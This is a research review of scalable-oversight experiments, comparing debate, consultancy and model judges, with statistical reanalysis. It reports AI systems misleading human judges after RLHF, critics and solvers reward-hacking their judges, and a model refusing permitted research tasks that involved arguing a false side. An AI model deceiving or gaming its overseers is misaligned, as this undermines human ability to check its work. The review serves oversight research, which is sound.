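| Judges | 194 MTurk workers | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters | 21 workers from Pareto |
| Screening | Short reading test | Hired for the study, most with debating experience | Two weeks of training and selection |
| Who argued | Freelance writers | People or GPT-4 | Mainly GPT-4-Turbo |
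| Access to the story | All of it | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Time | 90 seconds | No limit, but a small penalty for each extra round | At least nine minutes per judgement on average |
| Exchange between the two sides | None | Until the judge stopped it | Three rounds |
| Questions from the judge | No | Yes | In the interactive version |
| Accuracy with arguments for both answers | About 71% | 84% with human debaters | 88% |
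| Accuracy in the comparison conditions | About 67% with the story, 73% with excerpts | 74% in consultancy | 78% in consultancy, 60% without help |

Access to the story is probably an important difference. Judges who can search the story need the arguments less and can ignore them, as some of Parrish's judges did, while judges who see only quotations have to rely on the debaters. Michael and colleagues consider this difference a likely reason for their better result.

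Time could matter as much. Khan's judges read up to 900 words of transcript and spent more than 1,000 hours on 6,476 judgements, about six times as long per judgement as Parrish's limit allowed. The pilot tests tried longer limits, but only up to 120 seconds, so they cannot rule out a large benefit from several more minutes.

The number of rounds is a less convincing explanation. The two-turn study added a rebuttal and found no improvement. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with language models as judges, the judges were most accurate after one or two. Judges also don't seem to need the ability to ask questions, since Khan's judges did equally well without it.

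The studies' results also conflict less than they appear to, because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested what arguments add to excerpts. The other two studies tested what an opponent adds to a single adviser, and neither gave human judges quotations without arguments. Khan and colleagues did test this with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could then lie more easily.

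These results would make sense if judges mainly benefit from seeing quotations chosen by both sides. Debate would then beat consultancy because the opponent supplies quotations that a dishonest consultant leaves out, while the arguments would add little and sometimes mislead judges. Of the 16 judges who answered Khan's feedback survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Nobody has tested this explanation properly with people. The studies differed in whether judges could see the story, how much time they had, how good the judges were and how skilled the debaters were, so the separate effects of these factors are unknown. A better experiment would recruit one pool of judges and randomly vary whether they can see the story and whether they have 90 seconds or ten minutes. Within each combination, some judges would get only quotations and others would also get arguments.

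### Performance gap recovered

Raw accuracy is hard to compare across studies because judges start from different levels. Researchers sometimes use a measure called performance gap recovered, which expresses the improvement as a share of the distance between unaided judges and experts:

(accuracy with help − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy).

A value of 0% means that help made no difference, and 100% means that judges with help did as well as experts. The value is negative if help made judges less accurate.

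None of the three studies measured expert accuracy with the same questions and answer options. Khan and colleagues cite the 89% accuracy of full-text readers on QuALITY's hard questions. They consider this a lower bound because their own questions had unusually clear answers. The full-text readers also chose among four options instead of two. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from debaters' ratings of whether the official answer was right. The following table uses 89% and 100% as the two extremes.

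| Help | Unaided | With help | Gap recovered if experts score 89% | Gap recovered if experts score 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish: excerpts | 67% | 73% | 27% | 18% |
| Parrish: excerpts and arguments | 67% | 71% | 18% | 12% |
| Michael: consultancy | 50% (assumed) | 74% | 62% | 48% |
| Michael: debate | 50% (assumed) | 84% | 87% | 68% |
| Khan: consultancy | 60% | 78% | 62% | 45% |
| Khan: debate | 60% | 88% | 97% | 70% |

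The figure for Khan's debates is 97% or 70%, depending on the assumed ceiling, so it would be misleading to say that debate made judges almost as good as experts. The unaided baselines also differ, because Parrish's unaided judges had 90 seconds with the story, while Khan's had only the question and the two answers. Part of the gap that debate closed in the hidden-text studies therefore reflects information that a judge could have found by quickly searching the story.

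Khan and colleagues measured the expert score for language-model judges directly, by giving a judge the whole story. This expert judge was right 92.5% of the time, while non-expert models were right 48% of the time without help and 76% with debate. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between unaided non-experts and the expert. The human figures, by contrast, rely on an expert score from another study.

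### How much evidence 953 judgements provide

Khan's main test had 953 judgements but only 47 questions. About half of the judgements were debates. If these were all independent, the standard error of the 88% accuracy would be

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 477) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

But about ten judges assessed each question in a debate, and their verdicts are not fully independent. If the correct answer to a question is hard to show with quotations, several of them may get it wrong for that reason. At the other extreme, if all judges gave the same verdict on a question, the tenth would add nothing to the first. There would then be only 47 independent observations, with a standard error of

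√(0.88 × 0.12 / 47) ≈ 4.7 percentage points.

With *m* judgements per question, *n* judgements in total give about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between two judgements of the same question.

| Correlation between judgements of a question | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 points | 85% to 91% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 points | 84% to 92% |
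| 0.3 | 2.9 points | 82% to 94% |
| 1 | 4.7 points | 79% to 97% |

The correlation between judges' verdicts must be well below 1, because pooling several verdicts raised accuracy considerably, which could not happen if the judges always agreed. Each judge also read a separate transcript, so a badly argued debate affected only one verdict. Still, a standard error of two or three points is more believable than 1.5. The verdicts are also dependent because each of the 21 judges judged more than 20 debates.

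Judges scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance even in the worst case. The no-help baseline came from 480 judgements on 24 other questions, so its standard error could be as large as ten points. Combined with debate's standard error of 4.7 points, that gives a standard error of about 11 points for the difference. Debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is less certain. Judges saw the same questions in both formats, which gives the result some support because unusually easy questions would have raised both scores. The earlier trials support it more strongly, because they used 144 other questions and also favoured debate.

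The dataset from Michael and colleagues is smaller but repeats questions less often. Its 154 human debates covered just over 100 questions from more than 50 stories, so repeated questions are a minor problem, and the small number of debates is what mainly limits precision.

### An unreliable chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler form of help, in which participants chatted with a language model that often made mistakes. Nobody argued against the model, so participants had to catch its errors by asking follow-up questions or using what they already knew. On MMLU and time-limited QuALITY questions, participants with the model's help did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

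In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues (2025) question how far this result extends. They reanalysed the earlier data and concluded that participants had probably benefited from knowing things the model did not. If so, the result is weaker evidence about people's ability to check a model that knows more than they do, and the benefit should shrink as models improve.

In two new studies, participants knew that the model was usually right. The simple oversight methods tested had no overall advantage, although in the first study, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong. In the second, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. People who expect an answer to be correct may search for support and stop when they find some.

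Researchers can't measure the benefit of oversight just by comparing people who have help with people who don't, because anyone can improve by accepting a good model's answers. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, and a judge catches half of its errors but wrongly rejects 20% of its correct answers. The judge is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% of the time, barely better than accepting every answer. If the model's accuracy rises to 90% and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge is right only 77% of the time, well below the model.

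Debate and consultancy experiments avoid this problem by making each side equally likely to be right, so judges gain nothing by automatically trusting what they are told. This design tests more cleanly whether people can detect errors, but it also removes the expectation that made participants overconfident in the second new study.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about science and technology, on which people might already hold a mistaken belief. Judges of obscure science-fiction stories, by contrast, rarely have an opinion before they start. In one example, judges decided whether American policy in the 1970s limited an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. Someone who believes that such aircraft never existed would tend to choose the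 wrong statement.

The researchers collected 507 judgements through Prolific. Participants needed English as their first language and an approval rate of 95%. About half started with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements and said how confident they were. Those in the debate groups then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words per side, and chose again. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

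| What participants judged | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| The statements debated | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Related statements on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| The statements debated, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| The statements debated, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Statements defended by a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the 16-point gain in the first row was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.028). The percentages imply that this group had 92 people, so the gain is a net change of 15 verdicts. The group's initial accuracy was also unusually low. If that was partly due to chance, some of the improvement could be a return to the level of the other groups. The group's final accuracy was not significantly higher than guessing or than the consultancy group's accuracy.

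The results from the other debate groups make it more likely that the effect is real but smaller. Across the three groups that judged the same statements before and after a debate, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%, weighting each group by the size its percentages imply. Confidence after the debate also somewhat predicted accuracy. In the groups that judged alone or before talking to other people, judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate, much as online research did in the study by Recchia and colleagues.

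These judges were still far less accurate than those who read debates about stories. They had no practice, the debates were shorter, and many participants had to change their minds instead of forming a first opinion. The debaters also had no source text from which to show verified quotations. If quotations from both sides account for much of debate's success on stories, the lack of a source text could be the most important difference. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts in each field check them, so some of the answer key may be wrong.

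Few participants are likely to have used a chatbot for their first answers. The commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested were right on 84% to 93% of the statements before reading a debate. If many participants had consulted such a model, their initial accuracy would have been well above 50%.

As judges, the same models gained much less from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose significantly, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to adopt a general belief that was true in half of the cases, debate significantly improved the accuracy of two of the five commercial models.

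The paper's title overstates the contrast between people and models. Most of the commercial models already gave the correct answer before a debate, so the debate could do little except reinforce that answer or lead them to a wrong one. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often than any group of human judges.

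## What the results say about overseeing stronger systems

The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were right 88% of the time after reading debates. To conclude from this that people could supervise a more capable AI system in a similar way, researchers have to accept five premises:

1. The judges' disadvantage resembles the one that people will have when they supervise a stronger system.
2. The answers and arguments resemble those of a system that developers have trained to win approval.
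3. The judges resemble the people who will do the supervising.
4. The answer key is correct, so measured accuracy is close to real accuracy.
5. Where a language model took the place of a human judge, people would have judged in much the same way.

An experiment can still be useful if one of these is false, but its results then say less about stronger systems.

### Lacking a text and lacking the concepts

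A quotation can show a judge a passage they haven't seen, but it helps much less if they lack the concepts to understand it. A team at New York University tried to test debate on such judges. It hired five people through Pareto who had no programming experience but had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues. Each question showed a function (a short piece of code), an input and two possible outputs, and the judge had to say which output the function would produce. Either two language models each argued for a different output, or a single consultant argued for one. Judges could also search the web.

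The team stopped after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. In the first, GPT-4-Turbo argued about fairly easy questions and defended wrong answers badly. In the second, the team used harder questions and Claude 3 Opus. The model refused to help whenever the instructions hinted at lying, so the team removed those instructions. The team also gave the models a step-by-step record of the code running, and altered the dishonest side's copy to support the wrong output. The models still made obvious mistakes, whichever answer they were defending.

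Judges did so well in consultancy that the team considered the set-up invalid. The team had wanted to study an expert who could exploit a judge's ignorance, but its models couldn't do that. The result is therefore not evidence against debate, or evidence that non-programmers can supervise programmers. To test a gap in concepts between judge and expert, researchers need a model that knows the subject well and can convincingly defend a false claim about it.

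Models have since become much better at programming, but developers still train them to be truthful. Carro and colleagues worried that their debaters, copies of Claude Opus 4.5, would come to argue the same position in different words, so they required each one to keep to a consistent line of argument.

A judge who lacks the concepts may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight research focuses far more on whether judges reach the right verdict than on whether they find the real error. They collected long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the artificial language Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions came with experts' notes on what was wrong. A model that judges these solutions gets one score for calling them correct or flawed and another for naming the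 same error as the expert. Some of the programming items contain only arguments that reach the right verdict about a program but misidentify its error.

Judges who reject flawed solutions for the wrong reason may stop rejecting them when the system improves. Suppose judges reject 80% of flawed solutions, but in half of those rejections they object only to something harmless, such as clumsy wording, so they find the real error in just 40% of the flawed solutions. A system that learned to write more smoothly could bring the rejection rate down toward 40% without making fewer errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested language models, not people, so their results don't show how often human judges are right for the wrong reason.

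### Answers trained to win approval

In most debate experiments, researchers instruct a model to argue for an answer. Khan and colleagues went a little further by keeping the most convincing of 16 drafts. Training applies far more pressure, because it repeatedly changes the model to produce more of whatever won approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this pressure affects human judges. They used reinforcement learning to train two small language models, one to answer questions about QuALITY stories and one to solve programming problems. For the story questions, the reward came from another model that imitated human ratings. They tried one version of this reward model based on ratings of arguments about the stories and another based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming model was rewarded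 for passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the story answers. All were native English speakers, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes with the story, the two options and the model's argument. Ten engineering and computer science students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

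| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. To make the false positive rates comparable, Wen and colleagues calculated them only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, judges did worse than chance after training. About half of the story answers were wrong, so if judges had changed only how they treated wrong answers, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate would have raised approval by about 12 points. Approval rose by only six, which suggests judges also rejected more correct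 answers.

The judges did worse on the trained model's answers even though they tried at least as hard. Those reading stories used the full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Yet some of its wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (the small named parts into which programmers divide their code) and more complicated branching.

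### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that much of this result may come from flaws in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward model did not see the story. The model being trained could therefore rarely work out the right answer and got no extra reward for giving it, so persuasion was the main way to raise its reward.

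Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the reward based on general preferences. They switched to a newer model that could read whole stories, and gave the story to the reward model too. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model also seems to have made a difference.

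They did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is a version of the critique that includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real raters have too little time to check each answer against a long text, and because earlier debate studies had also hidden the story from judges. They add that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs.

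The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model in training. Supervisors of a stronger system may well be unable to check its answers, but that system could usually produce the right answer. The model in this experiment usually couldn't, so it had to make wrong answers convincing. The experiment is good evidence that training against a judge who can't check the answers can produce text that fools people, including people with relevant skills, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

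*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but it also made misleading language more common. On questions about politics, it increased vague "weasel words" by about 10%.

### Training with an opponent

An opponent that points out errors might prevent training from teaching a model to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One model wrote solutions, and a weaker model with fixed abilities judged whether each final answer was correct. The solver earned a reward for every solution the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned a reward when the judge rejected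 it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions, and accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic helped the judge distinguish correct from incorrect answers for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the real answers. Debate with a critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the last two figures.

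The two-point gain is small, but the longer period of stable accuracy may be more useful, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its critiques became very long and it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also left honest critics less room to explain a complicated error. They expect models trained through debate to exploit the judge unless researchers add restrictions like this. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

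These results make it hard to predict from Khan's 88% how well people would judge trained debaters. An opponent can protect a judge during training, but only if the rules stop debaters from winning through style. The judge in this experiment was a language model, so the results do not show which rules would protect a human judge.

### Persuasive systems

A stronger system may also be more persuasive than any person or model the judges faced in these studies. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a political position, discuss it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rate their agreement again. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the topics and spent an average of eight paid hours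 preparing. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from how much the systems can write. In the first experiment, the systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human message length and reply speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

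The political positions had no correct answer, so the experiments did not measure how often AI can convince people of something false. They still cast doubt on comparisons that use human experts as the most dangerous advisers. Michael and colleagues found that human consultants deceived judges much more often than GPT-4 did, but a newer model might easily deceive them more often than humans do. Debate offers some protection because both sides can be equally persuasive. A consultant has no opponent, so a word limit may be one of the few defences.

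### Flaws that neither side can locate

Giving both debaters the same abilities doesn't help if arguing honestly is harder than arguing dishonestly. Researchers found this in 2020 when they tested debate on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the faulty step. The honest debater could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

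They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor. A quick mathematical test shows it is not prime, so it must have smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing where the factors are. The dishonest debater can then say that the proof behind the test must contain an error that is hard to find.

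Checking a few steps doesn't help the judge much. Suppose that an argument has 100 steps and is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one flaw. If the judge checks five random steps and finds nothing wrong, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only

1 / (1 + 0.95) ≈ 51%.

To be 90% sure, the judge would have to check 89 of the 100 steps. The researchers therefore doubted that debate could verify arguments much longer than the debaters could fully check. They believed many important decisions depend on such arguments.

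This problem rarely arises with questions about stories, because the arguments are short, an opponent can answer a misleading quotation with a different quotation, and the judge can understand both. High accuracy on stories is therefore weak evidence that judges will be accurate on long technical arguments.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the same weakness in existing forms of debate that break a problem into smaller parts. Theorists have proposed a new form, prover-estimator debate, to reduce it. That work is mathematical, and we still don't know how often real systems would produce obfuscated arguments.

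### Crowdworkers and future overseers

Nobody knows who will supervise much more capable systems. Developers might keep hiring large numbers of raters, or they might give a few specialists weeks to investigate one important answer with the help of other AI systems. Experiments with crowdworkers could overestimate how well those raters would do and underestimate how well the specialists would.

The results overstate how well people can oversee stronger systems if employers can't afford to screen raters as strictly as researchers do. Raters who expect a system to be right may also search less carefully for mistakes, as people did in the experiments on confirmation bias.

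Crowdworkers may make little use of help that a professional would use fully. The non-programmers in the New York University pilots could search the web, but visited fewer than one website per question on average. A trained investigator could ask both debaters what to look up and then check it, run experiments, consult colleagues, and refuse to decide until the evidence was clear.

Judges with relevant skills can still be misled, however. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew Python and could run the code, yet they accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Professional programmers might do better, but Wen and colleagues did not compare judges of different ability. Hackenburg and colleagues found that knowledge of an issue reduced AI's advantage over human persuaders, but only from 7.0 to 5.4 percentage points.

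Training people to recognise manipulation may not be enough to protect them from it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the 13 judges who alluded to the bias in a debate sided with the biased debater about as often as the other judges did.

The gap in ability between a system and its judge probably matters more than the judge's credentials. A physicist evaluating a proof far beyond current physics could be in the same position as a crowdworker judging a GPQA question. Researchers could study this by giving the same debates to crowdworkers, people with some training and specialists. If debate helped all three groups about equally, it would be more plausible that debate would also help specialists judge a stronger system.

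### Where the answer key comes from

Sandwiching requires experts who do better than the model. GPQA once met this requirement, but models now do well on graduate-level science questions. When a model matches or beats the experts, researchers can no longer tell from a disagreement which one is wrong.

Even a small number of errors in the answer key becomes a serious problem at that point. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that the key is wrong on a share *e* of them, and that a model has true accuracy *a* and makes errors unrelated to those in the key. When the model and the key disagree, the probability that the key is wrong is

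*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

| Model's true accuracy | Accuracy measured against a key with 5% errors | Share of disagreements where the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68% | 11% |
| 90% | 86% | 32% |
| 95% | 91% | 50% |
| 99% | 94% | 84% |

The same formula applies to judges. As an oversight method improves, a growing share of the judges' apparent mistakes are mistakes in the answer key. Training judges with feedback from this key would eventually teach them to repeat its errors.

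Better answer keys are expensive, and experts can't always provide them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues collected 319 medical items, but experts marked only 222 as reliable. For Lojban, the figure was 120 out of 192. The proportion was much higher for programming (1,266 out of 1,296) and mathematics (all 190).

Some tasks don't need an expert answer key because a computer can check the answer. It can run a program against a set of tests, and proof-checking software can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones. These checks still work when the system is far better than any person, which makes programming and mathematics attractive subjects for oversight research.

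Tests can miss an error that appears only with certain inputs. In one of Wen's examples, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the larger set that came with the problem. A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the person intended. If someone wants to prove that a program is secure but their definition of security leaves out stolen passwords, a valid proof won't cover them either.

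Supervisors most need help with tasks that have no known correct answers to check against. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observe that if correct answers were available, developers would simply train on them. They want to use debate for tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and decisions that involve conflicting values. Results from tasks with known answers may not carry over to these.

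People with the full text can still write a good answer key for questions about stories, however capable the debaters are. Researchers can also plant an error in a solution they know to be correct. But a planted error may be easier to find than one made by a capable system, and neither approach covers questions that no person can answer.

### Language models as judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use weaker language models as judges instead. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which let them compare oversight methods on nine tasks, including long texts, mathematics, logic and questions about images. They used 128 questions per task and generated about five million model responses. Gemini 1.5 Pro produced most of the arguments, and the judges were equally capable or weaker models.

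Debate beat consultancy on every task. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer directly only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On tasks without hidden information, it had a small advantage or none. This casts serious doubt on any conclusion based only on stories, because a stronger system will often have no hidden text to quote.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend, as an ordinary assistant would. In consultancy, the judge was as convinced when the model chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judge was much better at rejecting wrong choices and a little worse at accepting right ones.

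*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent helps if nothing is hidden. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed, and the judge then decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the model that proposed the solution. Neither side had to defend a position it considered false, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with consultants who have to lie half the time.

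The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

| Task | Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
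| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 points |

A gap in problem-solving ability between the stronger model and the judge did not guarantee that debate would help. In two of the programming pairs, the stronger model led the judge by almost the same amount (8.5 and 8.7 points), but debate helped substantially in only one. With a simpler prompt, the gain in that pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points but remained significant.

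Elasky and colleagues think two conditions explain the results. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Where both conditions held, false positive rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis.

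It is much less clear whether human judges would behave like these models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that current training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates, and they call for comparisons with people. Carro and colleagues compared the two and found that debate helped people but had mixed effects on models. Combining several judges' votes, with some weighted more than others, raised people's accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no way of combining model judges' votes significantly improved accuracy.

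Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three model judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. Pooling helped Khan's human judges much more, though each had read a separate debate. Many model verdicts may therefore provide much less independent evidence than the same number of human verdicts.

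A substitute for human judges can also agree with them before training and become unreliable afterwards. The two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used as a reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts on programs, almost as high as the 0.63 between two people. Yet a model trained to pass those tests became much better at getting incorrect programs past human judges. A high correlation on ordinary answers doesn't show what will happen when a system is rewarded for exploiting the remaining differences between the substitute and people.

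Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect that developers might naturally use one generation of models to supervise the training of the next. An experiment with a model judge tests this arrangement directly, because the model is not standing in for a human judge. But people would still need some way to find out whether the older model's judgements were reliable.

### What an easy test can rule out

Researchers can defend these experiments without claiming that all five premises are true. A method that fails with honest, attentive judges on easy questions is unlikely to work when the questions are harder and the system is trying to mislead the judges. A cheap experiment on stories could therefore eliminate bad methods before anyone pays for more difficult experiments.

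This argument works best when the easy test has everything the method needs. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments didn't help under a 90-second limit, but debate did much better in later studies, so abandoning it in 2022 would have been a mistake. The New York University pilots failed because the models were too weak to pose the intended problem.

A method can look worse when the gap between judge and debater is small than when it is large. If Elasky and colleagues are right, an opponent helps only when it recognises errors better than the judge does, so an experiment with closely matched models could find no benefit even though a stronger critic would help a great deal. Some of debate's benefit may also appear only during training, as in the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, where the judge's performance without a critic got steadily worse.

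Another defence is that comparisons between methods may hold even when the accuracy figures do not. Khan's judges would probably not be right 88% of the time about a stronger system's research, but debate might still work better than consultancy. Careless judges or errors in the key usually lower both scores, so the better method can remain ahead. Debate consistently beat consultancy in the nine tasks that Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested, which supports this view.

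But debate's advantage depends partly on what researchers compare it with. Consultants who must defend a wrong answer half the time are easy to beat, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledge. Debate had a clear advantage over a judge who simply answers the question only when there was hidden text. Training could change how these methods rank again, since a critic without a word limit learned to win almost every debate.

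A comparison would be more convincing if it held for human judges after researchers trained the debaters to win those judges' approval. Khan and colleagues used human judges but did not train the debaters this way. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained the debaters but used a language model as the judge.
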